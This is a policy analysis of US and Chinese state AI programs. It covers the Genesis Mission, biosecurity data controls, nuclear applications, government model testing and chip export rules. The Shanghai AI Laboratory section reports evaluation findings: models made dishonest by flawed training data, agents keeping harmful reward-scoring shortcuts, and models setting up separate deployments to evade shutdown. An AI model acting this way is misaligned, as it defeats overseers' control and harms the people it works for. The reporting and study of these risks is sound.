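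CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports assessments that commercial models are "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological weapons. It also warns that future design tools descended from the genome model Evo 2 could help create more harmful pathogens. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo 1, to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses are harmless to people, and the experiment still needed skilled staff.

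The biotechnology challenge has peaceful aims, such as better biofuels. To reach them, the department wants AI to learn how genes produce traits and to "guide autonomous experimentation". The same method could predict which mutations help a virus spread between people if the training data included experiments on that question, so much of the danger depends on the data.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, proposes controls on a narrow band of biological data, and more than 100 researchers have endorsed them. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the controls to those on health records and reports that most biological data would stay open. A related framework sorts pathogen data into five levels of risk. Evo 2's developers had already left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of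 its training data, but anyone with suitable data can restore some of the missing ability by training an open model further. This supports controlling the data as well as the model, though data controls would hinder vaccine researchers, who need some of the same data.

The EBRC (2026), a consortium of engineering biologists, warned in April that agencies were already mobilizing biological data for Genesis "without coordinated governance". It wants the federal government to build a system that checks users before they can access sensitive datasets.

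The immediate risk from Genesis is probably small, because its users are vetted and the department's biologists work mostly on plants, microbes and the environment. The risk grows if models or data leave the platform, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

### The Institute for Law & AI's proposals

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) discuss the legal side of this problem in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*. Federal rules clearly cover federally funded research, but they may not cover experiments in a private laboratory, which a private scientist could combine with a federal model.

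Sokhansanj and Arnold want the government to use Genesis as an occasion to finish its overdue biosafety policies. A May 2025 executive order had told the White House science office to revise the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, replace a withdrawn policy on dangerous pathogen research, and plan how to oversee research that has no federal funding. The first two were due by early September 2025. By December, two agencies had banned funding for some dangerous pathogen research, but several of the policies were unfinished. Sokhansanj and Arnold also ask for guidance on how biosafety rules apply when AI helps design research, and for clear policies on data and access.

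Neither the Energy Department nor the White House is known to have replied. The consortium's safety group could answer some of the technical questions, but it cannot write rules for private laboratories.

### Plutonium, archives and paperwork

One weapons challenge calls for agents that "invent and test new plutonium purification methods" and give scientists only the best options to review. This would cut months of development to days. It is unclear from the description whether the agents would test their ideas in simulations or with real material. If they use real material, the scientists' review would come too late to prevent risky experiments. Having a person approve every step first would be safer, but approving 500 steps at two minutes each would take almost 17 hours.

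The plan to digitize old nuclear research includes classified records of weapons tests. The department promises access controls at every level of classification. It will need them because one stolen account could expose decades of organized records, more than a thief could carry out of a paper archive.

A third challenge is the safety rules themselves, which the department describes as slow and fragmented for hazardous facilities. It says that mostly well-intended policies are "no longer compatible" with the urgency of weapons production. It wants AI to automate safety analyses and write work plans, with audit logs and expert oversight. Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group near Lawrence Livermore, worries that a system could rely on outdated records or misstate a requirement, leaving workers without the right protection. The concern is reasonable, although the group opposes much of Livermore's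 weapons work. Preventing such mistakes requires someone with the time and authority to reject the AI's plan, because audit logs only help investigators reconstruct a mistake afterward.

### Who in government can test for these dangers?

The national laboratories know more about nuclear weapons than any AI company. In August 2025, Anthropic and the weapons agency NNSA announced a filter that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. NNSA had tested Anthropic's model Claude and given the company a list of the warning signs NNSA could share, and Anthropic trained the filter to recognize them. In early tests, the filter sorted about 96% of questions correctly. In 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI agreed to study whether OpenAI's models could help people do biological laboratory work.

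The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handles most US government testing of company models. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. It had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. An industry representative quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) praised the center for working with companies "on a voluntary basis".

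Tests designed for chatbots may miss dangerous biological models, because a specialized model can be dangerous without being able to hold a conversation. In testimony to a House subcommittee, the biosecurity researcher Pannu (2025) asked Congress to let the center define which biological models pose risks to society, and to fund it to track AI agents and robotics in biology.

The commercial models inside Genesis have probably had some government testing, but there is no public evidence that CAISI has tested the laboratories' own scientific models, or a complete system that combines a model, restricted data and a robot. A language model that is safe on its own could become dangerous when connected to tools that provide capabilities it lacks.

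### China's duties on public institutes

China's safety requirements depend mostly on the type of research rather than on who funds it. Its 2021 biosecurity law requires approval or registration for higher-risk biotechnology research. Since December 2023, institutions doing ethically sensitive AI research have needed an ethics committee, and outside experts must recheck some projects, including those on highly autonomous systems that could endanger people.

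China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt research institutes that do not offer a model to the public. It is less clear whether the exemption covers an institute that posts a model's weights for anyone to download, as Shanghai AI Laboratory does. The National AI Fund, Shenzhen's computing vouchers and the national computing network have no publicly known rule requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities. The best-known condition on state money is the use of domestic chips, which is unrelated to model safety.

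### Shanghai's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the most detailed work on frontier risk of any institute in the two countries' programs. It wrote a voluntary framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organization, and applied it to 18 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

The framework considers where a model operates, who or what could cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning of it. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone and can be released normally with monitoring. Those between the lines need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, its development or use must be suspended.

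No model crossed a red line. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated five of the seven risk areas in a second report with the same title.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | Update in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green | More realistic attack tests |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow not ruled out for most models | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow | Newer reasoning models more persuasive |
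| Deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | 1–5% of flawed training data made models dishonest in other areas |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All green | Agents kept unsafe shortcuts and reused unsafe tools |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New test under threat of shutdown |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned | None |

The biology result is a problem for the framework because models in the yellow zone should have a controlled release, but 13 of the 18 models already had downloadable weights. Concordia has since worked with Zhipu (known internationally as Z.AI) on guidance for open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues published it in November 2026 as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

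In the new self-replication test, each model ran as a service on a cluster of computers while another program kept shutting down its copies. The researchers told the model to keep the service available. To pass, it had to set up a separate deployment that the other program would not shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, did this in 70% of trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 50%. Qwen2.5-72B made copies in 80% of trials, but always in the original deployment, where the program kept removing them, so it never passed.

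Liu and colleagues describe this as escape from a threat to the model's existence. The model could equally have been following instructions as a competent administrator would, since the task required the service to stay up and did not forbid a new deployment. The test shows that models could copy a service without step-by-step help, but it is weak evidence that they wanted to survive. It also used the older models from 2025.

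The findings on agents matter more for automated science. Agents that built up their own memory and tools often kept shortcuts that scored well but harmed the people they worked for. Reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection. A laboratory that lets agents write and save their own tools should check those tools rather than rely on instructions to the model.

### Are public programs easier to oversee?

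Supporters of public AI can point to advantages in oversight and openness. The Energy Department has to justify its budget to Congress, and the House committee refused money for more AI machines until it understood the plans. The department also publishes its challenges and the names of its team leaders, while a private company can keep comparable plans secret.

Public oversight covers spending better than safety. The order does not require the annual report to be published, and classified work does not go through normal public review. Tri-Valley CAREs notes that Livermore leads 10 first-phase Genesis projects and has joined 19 others, but has not disclosed which facilities each project would use or what funding it might get. The group says about 89% of the laboratory's requested 2027 budget is for nuclear weapons, so even its basic science may strengthen weapons work.

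Leading AI companies usually publish the results of dangerous-capability tests when they release a major new model. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but it was written for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, not for federal laboratories. For now, the public can learn more about the biological risks of a new Claude model than about those of a model trained for Genesis.

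### The state as builder and regulator

The US Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974, after critics said promotion had weakened its safety work. The Energy Department inherited the nuclear weapons complex and still regulates most of its own nuclear sites, so it is judging limits on its own work when it calls safety rules incompatible with its production goals.

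The model consortium has a smaller version of the problem. In a chart from the Department of Energy (2026), Nathan Hodas leads the safety group and Stefan Wild leads the evaluation group, and together they also lead the team that develops the consortium's basic AI capabilities. If they held back a model, they would be delaying their own team's work. Still, they may be excellent at both jobs, and people who build a system often know best how it fails.

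Shanghai AI Laboratory provides the clearest evidence of the conflict in China. Neither of its two risk reports lists any of its own models among those tested. The July 2025 report was completed just before Intern-S1 came out, but that model had been available for about six months by the February 2026 update. The update covered a close relative of the Alibaba model on which Intern-S1 was built. Testing that relative would reveal some of the same risks, but not any added by Intern-S1's training on trillions of tokens of scientific data. The update also left out biology. The laboratory may have tested its models privately, or may have given priority to more popular ones.

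The Chinese Academy of Sciences is in a similar position. Its Institute of Automation started the Zidong Taichu models, and researchers there also worked with other Beijing institutes on *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of frontier risk tests.

Governments need not stop building models because of this conflict. NNSA could hardly have helped Anthropic recognize dangerous nuclear questions without its weapons knowledge. The better remedy is to separate building models from testing them, for example by having CAISI test Genesis models and publish what it safely can. But CAISI belongs to an administration that wants Genesis to succeed, so Congress would need to protect its independence. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* considers a stronger check, requiring lawmakers to approve the government's most important uses of AI. Such approval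 would be too slow to require for every laboratory agent, but it could suit a system that directs work with plutonium or dangerous pathogens.

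## Is rivalry pushing both governments toward direct sponsorship?

Rivalry has pushed both governments to do more in AI, mostly in chips, computing and scientific tools rather than frontier models. Its effect is clearest in China, where American chip controls have strengthened the case for making chips domestically and sharing scarce computers. In the United States, politicians cite rivalry with China to defend the Genesis Mission, but that has brought the program little new money. There is no public evidence that either government has started a state-run project to build a frontier model.

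### How rivalry could lead to sponsorship

The argument has four steps:

1. Officials in one country see the other's AI program and cannot be sure whether it serves science, industry or the military.
2. They assume the worst, because a lead in a technology with military uses could be hard to reverse.
3. They decide that private companies will not pay for some of the necessary work, or cannot protect it from spies.
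4. Their government takes over that work, and officials in the other country see a new threat.

Political scientists call this kind of spiral a security dilemma. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If governments think the first country to build it could dominate the rest, that belief alone could start an arms race.

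The third step is the weakest, because a frightened government has little reason to build models if its companies are already doing so with their own money. It can instead help them with permits and power, or try to slow the other side. Investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI in one funding round, so it is hard to argue that American companies will not pay to build models. The security concern is more serious, because a company may be unable to protect a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service.

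If rivalry is pushing both governments toward direct sponsorship, programs should start soon after a move by the other side, and officials should be able to name that move. The money should go to work that companies neglect, where it would do the most to close the gap with the other country. Spending that follows local politics, or that hardly increases, would suggest other motives.

### Did either side design a program in answer to the other?

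| Program | Start | Possible trigger | Does the timing fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, first phase | 2014 | US chip controls, from October 2022 | No, eight years too early |
| East Data, West Computing | February 2022 | US chip controls, from October 2022 | No, eight months too early |
| National AI Fund | January 2025 | Tighter US chip controls, same month | Only if planners expected them |
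| Genesis Mission | November 2025 | Chinese progress in AI and science | Partly, since much of the plan dates from 2024 |
| Agent on China's supercomputing network | December 2025 | Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Probably not |
| Genesis-Science-1 | July 2026 | Spread of Chinese open-weight models | Yes |

American documents often refer to rivalry but give few details about it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration declared that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence," according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The Genesis order used similar language four months later and invoked the Manhattan Project, but did not name China. Trump had already invoked that project in a March 2025 letter to his science adviser, which appears in the White House's *A New Golden Age* (2026). CSIS traces the Genesis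 Mission to that letter's aims, such as faster research and a stronger scientific enterprise, and adds its own argument that China is matching or overtaking the United States in scientific publications, facilities and talent.

Congress puts more emphasis on China. *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), a news agency report, describes a July hearing at which Republicans repeatedly called Genesis essential for staying ahead of China. The program was already eight months old, so the hearing is better evidence of how politicians defend it than of why the White House created it.

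The Chinese programs most like Genesis came before it or too soon afterward to be a response. The Chinese Academy of Sciences launched ScienceOne Omni in July 2025, and the State Council issued its AI Plus plan in August. The supercomputing network's agent appeared only weeks after Trump signed the Genesis order, so its developers must have done most of the work earlier. A response would take longer and might not be public.

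It is harder to tell whether rivalry prompted China's National AI Fund. Leia Wang notes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that the government set it up days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Planning for the 60 billion yuan fund probably began before then, and the Big Fund phase that supplied the money had existed since May 2024. But Washington had been tightening the controls for two years, so Chinese officials could easily have expected more.

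### Open models

The best American example of a response to China is the effort to produce open-weight models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese models. They found that American companies increasingly use these models, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. Their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative."

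The leading American developers earn money by selling access to their models, so they have little reason to give away the best weights. The Energy Department announced an open model, Genesis-Science-1, in July, and in August it asked companies and universities to help with more. Argonne National Laboratory quotes Mark McQuade, the chief executive of the department's partner Arcee, giving a reason for open models that has little to do with laboratory work: "A country cannot lead in AI if everything it leads in is closed."

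However, the department mostly gives scientific reasons, and Arcee has to obtain its own computing power. If Congress paid to train an open model that could compete with the best Chinese ones, rivalry would have led to something very close to direct sponsorship.

Each side also tends to exaggerate what the other government is doing. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was state-subsidized and state-controlled, 15 months before DeepSeek's first known state investment. The House committees wrote in November 2026 that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with support from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. That was partly true by then, but about four-fifths of the money DeepSeek raised in 2026 came from its founder and private investors.

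In China, a commentary on Huxiu called Genesis the Manhattan Project of the AI age and put federal funding at more than $5 billion. China Science Daily was more careful, reporting that the White House had not explained where the money would come from or over how many years it would be spent. Officials who base their response on the $5 billion figure would be responding to a much larger program than the one that exists.

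### What the chip controls changed

American chip controls gave China's existing computing network a new purpose. Planners first wanted to move computing work to western China, where power is cheap. By March 2026, when the government released its five-year plan for 2026–2030, the main problem was a shortage of good chips. In DigiChina's forum on the plan, Kendra Schaefer identifies three measures in the plan meant to get more out of existing hardware: the national network, tighter control of local data center projects, and a move to public clouds. She cites an estimate that puts cloud adoption at about 28% in China and roughly 60% in the United States, and attributes the gap to state-owned companies and government agencies that kept their computing in-house. She argues that the state can reduce waste directly but can do little to speed up the engineering of advanced chips.

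Paul Triolo, another contributor, compares the new plan with its predecessor, which officials wrote before the broad controls of 2022. The old plan treated chips and AI as part of ordinary industrial modernization, while the new one emphasizes breaking bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies. This change is good evidence that the controls mattered, although ChatGPT also appeared between the two plans and would have made AI more important anyway.

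The controls also affect model developers through government purchasing. Charles Sun writes in the same forum that Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the plan was final, because large public contracts effectively require this. The Finance Ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20% price advantage when officials compare bids. These incentives let the state influence what a developer builds without owning any of the company.

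A shortage alone cannot explain China's policy, because Beijing has also turned down American chips. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The same month, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to let the H200 in. Beijing may have been bargaining or protecting Huawei's sales. But it also had reason to distrust a supply that Washington could cut off again, and a temporary easing of the controls would not remove that concern.

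### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. In May 2026 the Commerce Department reminded exporters that they need a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). Such a company could still use chips that someone else owned, for example in Malaysia. The department closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

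The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that provides "significant" computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance." This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. At 16 bits, the threshold is:

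12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second = 0.75 exaflops

The rule's limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100s, or a little over a third as many chips as trained DeepSeek's V3. Running at 40% of its peak, a cluster of this size would need almost four years to complete the 2024 Llama example. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among several sites, because linked data centers count as one. Operators already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The rule leaves Chinese companies enough computing abroad to serve some customers, but not enough to train a large model in a reasonable time.

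It is too early to see the effects. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. Developers who lose access would need more computing inside China, where the state carriers and local governments control about half the market. The rule could therefore make them more dependent on the state, the opposite of what American critics of Chinese subsidies want.

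### Domestic explanations in China

Local politics explains many of China's data centers better than rivalry does. Wang writes that officials change posts every three to five years and want projects that show measurable progress before their next review. Developers proposed more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024, many outside the west, although the national plan favors the west. A government concerned mainly with catching up would have put its best chips in a few very large clusters. China has some of these, but also hundreds of small centers, many half-empty.

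The Chinese state's large role in venture capital also has domestic causes. Foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018, but only about 20% in 2023. By 2024, state-owned capital supplied 82% of new contributions to venture funds. American restrictions and the fear of more drove some investors away. But Beijing had also restricted an important source of private money in 2018 and frightened technology investors with its 2021 crackdown, so the state was partly replacing private investment that its own policies had reduced.

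Chips fit the rivalry argument much better. Private investors had little interest in funding a full domestic supply chain while foreign chips were better and easy to buy. China already wanted self-reliance when it started the Big Fund in 2014, before the current export controls, but Washington made that goal more urgent by banning sales to the telecom company ZTE in 2018 and blacklisting Huawei in 2019. Beijing raised the fund's second phase later in 2019 and its third and largest phase after the 2022 controls.

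### Domestic explanations in the United States

The American laboratories needed a new large program regardless of rivalry with China. Their Exascale Computing Project, which cost about $1.8 billion and produced software for machines such as Frontier, was ending when the Energy Department proposed FASST in 2024. If the laboratories' interests shaped Genesis, its challenges should resemble their existing work, and IFP found that most of the original challenges do.

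The budget is the strongest evidence that fear of China is not the main cause. Officials compared Genesis with Apollo as well as the Manhattan Project, but NASA received more than 4% of federal spending in the mid-1960s. The $1.2 billion that the administration requested for Genesis in 2027 would be less than 0.02%, and the same budget would have cut other science. At the July hearing, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued that the administration was helping China by weakening American research. Republicans also cited China, but to defend the administration's program, so it is hard to infer either party's motives from what its members say about China in Congress.

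Companies also have a clear interest in Genesis, because the AI tools and computing credits they have pledged can bring them customers and access to the laboratories' expertise. The largest research project, the PROMETHEUS reactor partnership, has $60 million in federal money and more than $200 million from industry, according to China Science Daily, so companies were willing to help fund it. This does not prove that companies lobbied for Genesis or designed it, and some may have joined only because the government had already committed to it.

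Commercial interests can also work against rivalry. When Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, he announced that the US government would take 25% of the revenue. A government concerned only with staying ahead of China would probably have refused.

### Proposals for a state-run American project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans at every mental task. It was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations that year, according to MeriTalk. The commission suggested long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and priority access to supplies. The government would therefore have mainly commissioned the work from private companies rather than building the system itself.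 Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment strategy.

Commissioners Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken were still promoting the idea in a February 2025 interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Congress has not created the program, and the commission's priorities have changed. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal for a new agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. In August 2026 Kuiken called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation," according to Guancha, which cited Reuters. He wants Washington to treat data as an economic asset because he thinks China has benefited from doing so. This is the clearest case of an American adviser proposing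 to copy a Chinese program, although that program concerns data, not frontier models. The commission's November report also recommends security reviews of Chinese open models in sensitive uses, according to Radio Free Asia (2026).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect its secrets from Chinese intelligence, and that officials would not leave such a powerful technology in private hands. He expected the arrangement to be nominally voluntary, perhaps like the Pentagon's relationship with a defense contractor.

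His deadline is still one to two years away. He was right that officials would intervene more as models became dangerous, and that some companies would comply without a legal order. But although the government has intervened in releases, it has not paid for training or moved researchers into secure facilities. In its November chip rule, the Commerce Department also removed a Biden-era export classification for model weights, which it had not been enforcing. This suggests the government is not preparing to guard weights as state secrets.

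### Objections to a national project

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, objected to such a project in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argued that China would respond if the United States tried to build a decisive weapon. China could see the huge data centers from space, they wrote, and might sabotage them with cyberattacks or even missiles. They expected the threat of sabotage to deter both countries from racing to build superintelligence, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a first strike.

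The United States has not started a Manhattan Project for AI, so nobody has tested this prediction directly. But American companies are now building enormous data centers and say openly that they want superintelligence, and there is no public evidence that China has sabotaged one of these centers. China's leaders may not believe that a decisive breakthrough is close. They may also prefer to copy American models, which is cheaper and less dangerous than sabotage and makes their own state project less necessary. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

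*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a different objection. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If China believes this too, a race makes war more likely and encourages both sides to take less care to keep the AI under control. The paper describes this as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident that the other will also hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would do better by racing regardless of what the other did.

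The difference matters because measures such as data center inspections can improve trust, although neither country has agreed to any such measures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also warns that an American project could alarm China into a race, but notes a possible advantage in that the project's leaders could redirect it toward technology for enforcing a halt if they decided the work was too dangerous.

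### The Chinese debate

Supporters of China's "whole-nation system" cite the program that built the country's first nuclear weapons and satellite, for which the state concentrated scarce scientists and money on a few goals. Others argue that AI's value comes from wide use in factories, hospitals and offices, which a secret central project would do little to promote. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo both to use the whole-nation system for AI and to emphasize applications.

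In practice, the two approaches cover different technologies. In its October 2025 recommendations for the five-year plan, the Communist Party called for a whole-nation effort on chips, machine tools, basic software and several other fields, but not on AI models. For AI, the plan emphasizes spreading its use. It calls only for exploring paths toward "general-purpose" AI, a term that Johanna Costigan, another DigiChina contributor, says has more to do with a tool's range of uses than with humanlike intelligence. The government's 2026 work report did not mention the subject. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI.

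The case for wide use has grown stronger since then. Chinese open models have spread quickly at home and abroad, and *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, suggests that using them in factories and robots could produce valuable data that American developers lack. Wide use would then be a way to compete at the frontier as well as an alternative to competing there. Supporters of mobilization have won money for chips, where China is furthest behind. They may yet get the computers for a larger project, because the five-year plan also proposes to explore "ultra-large" AI computing clusters, which could serve ordinary customers or train a single very large model.
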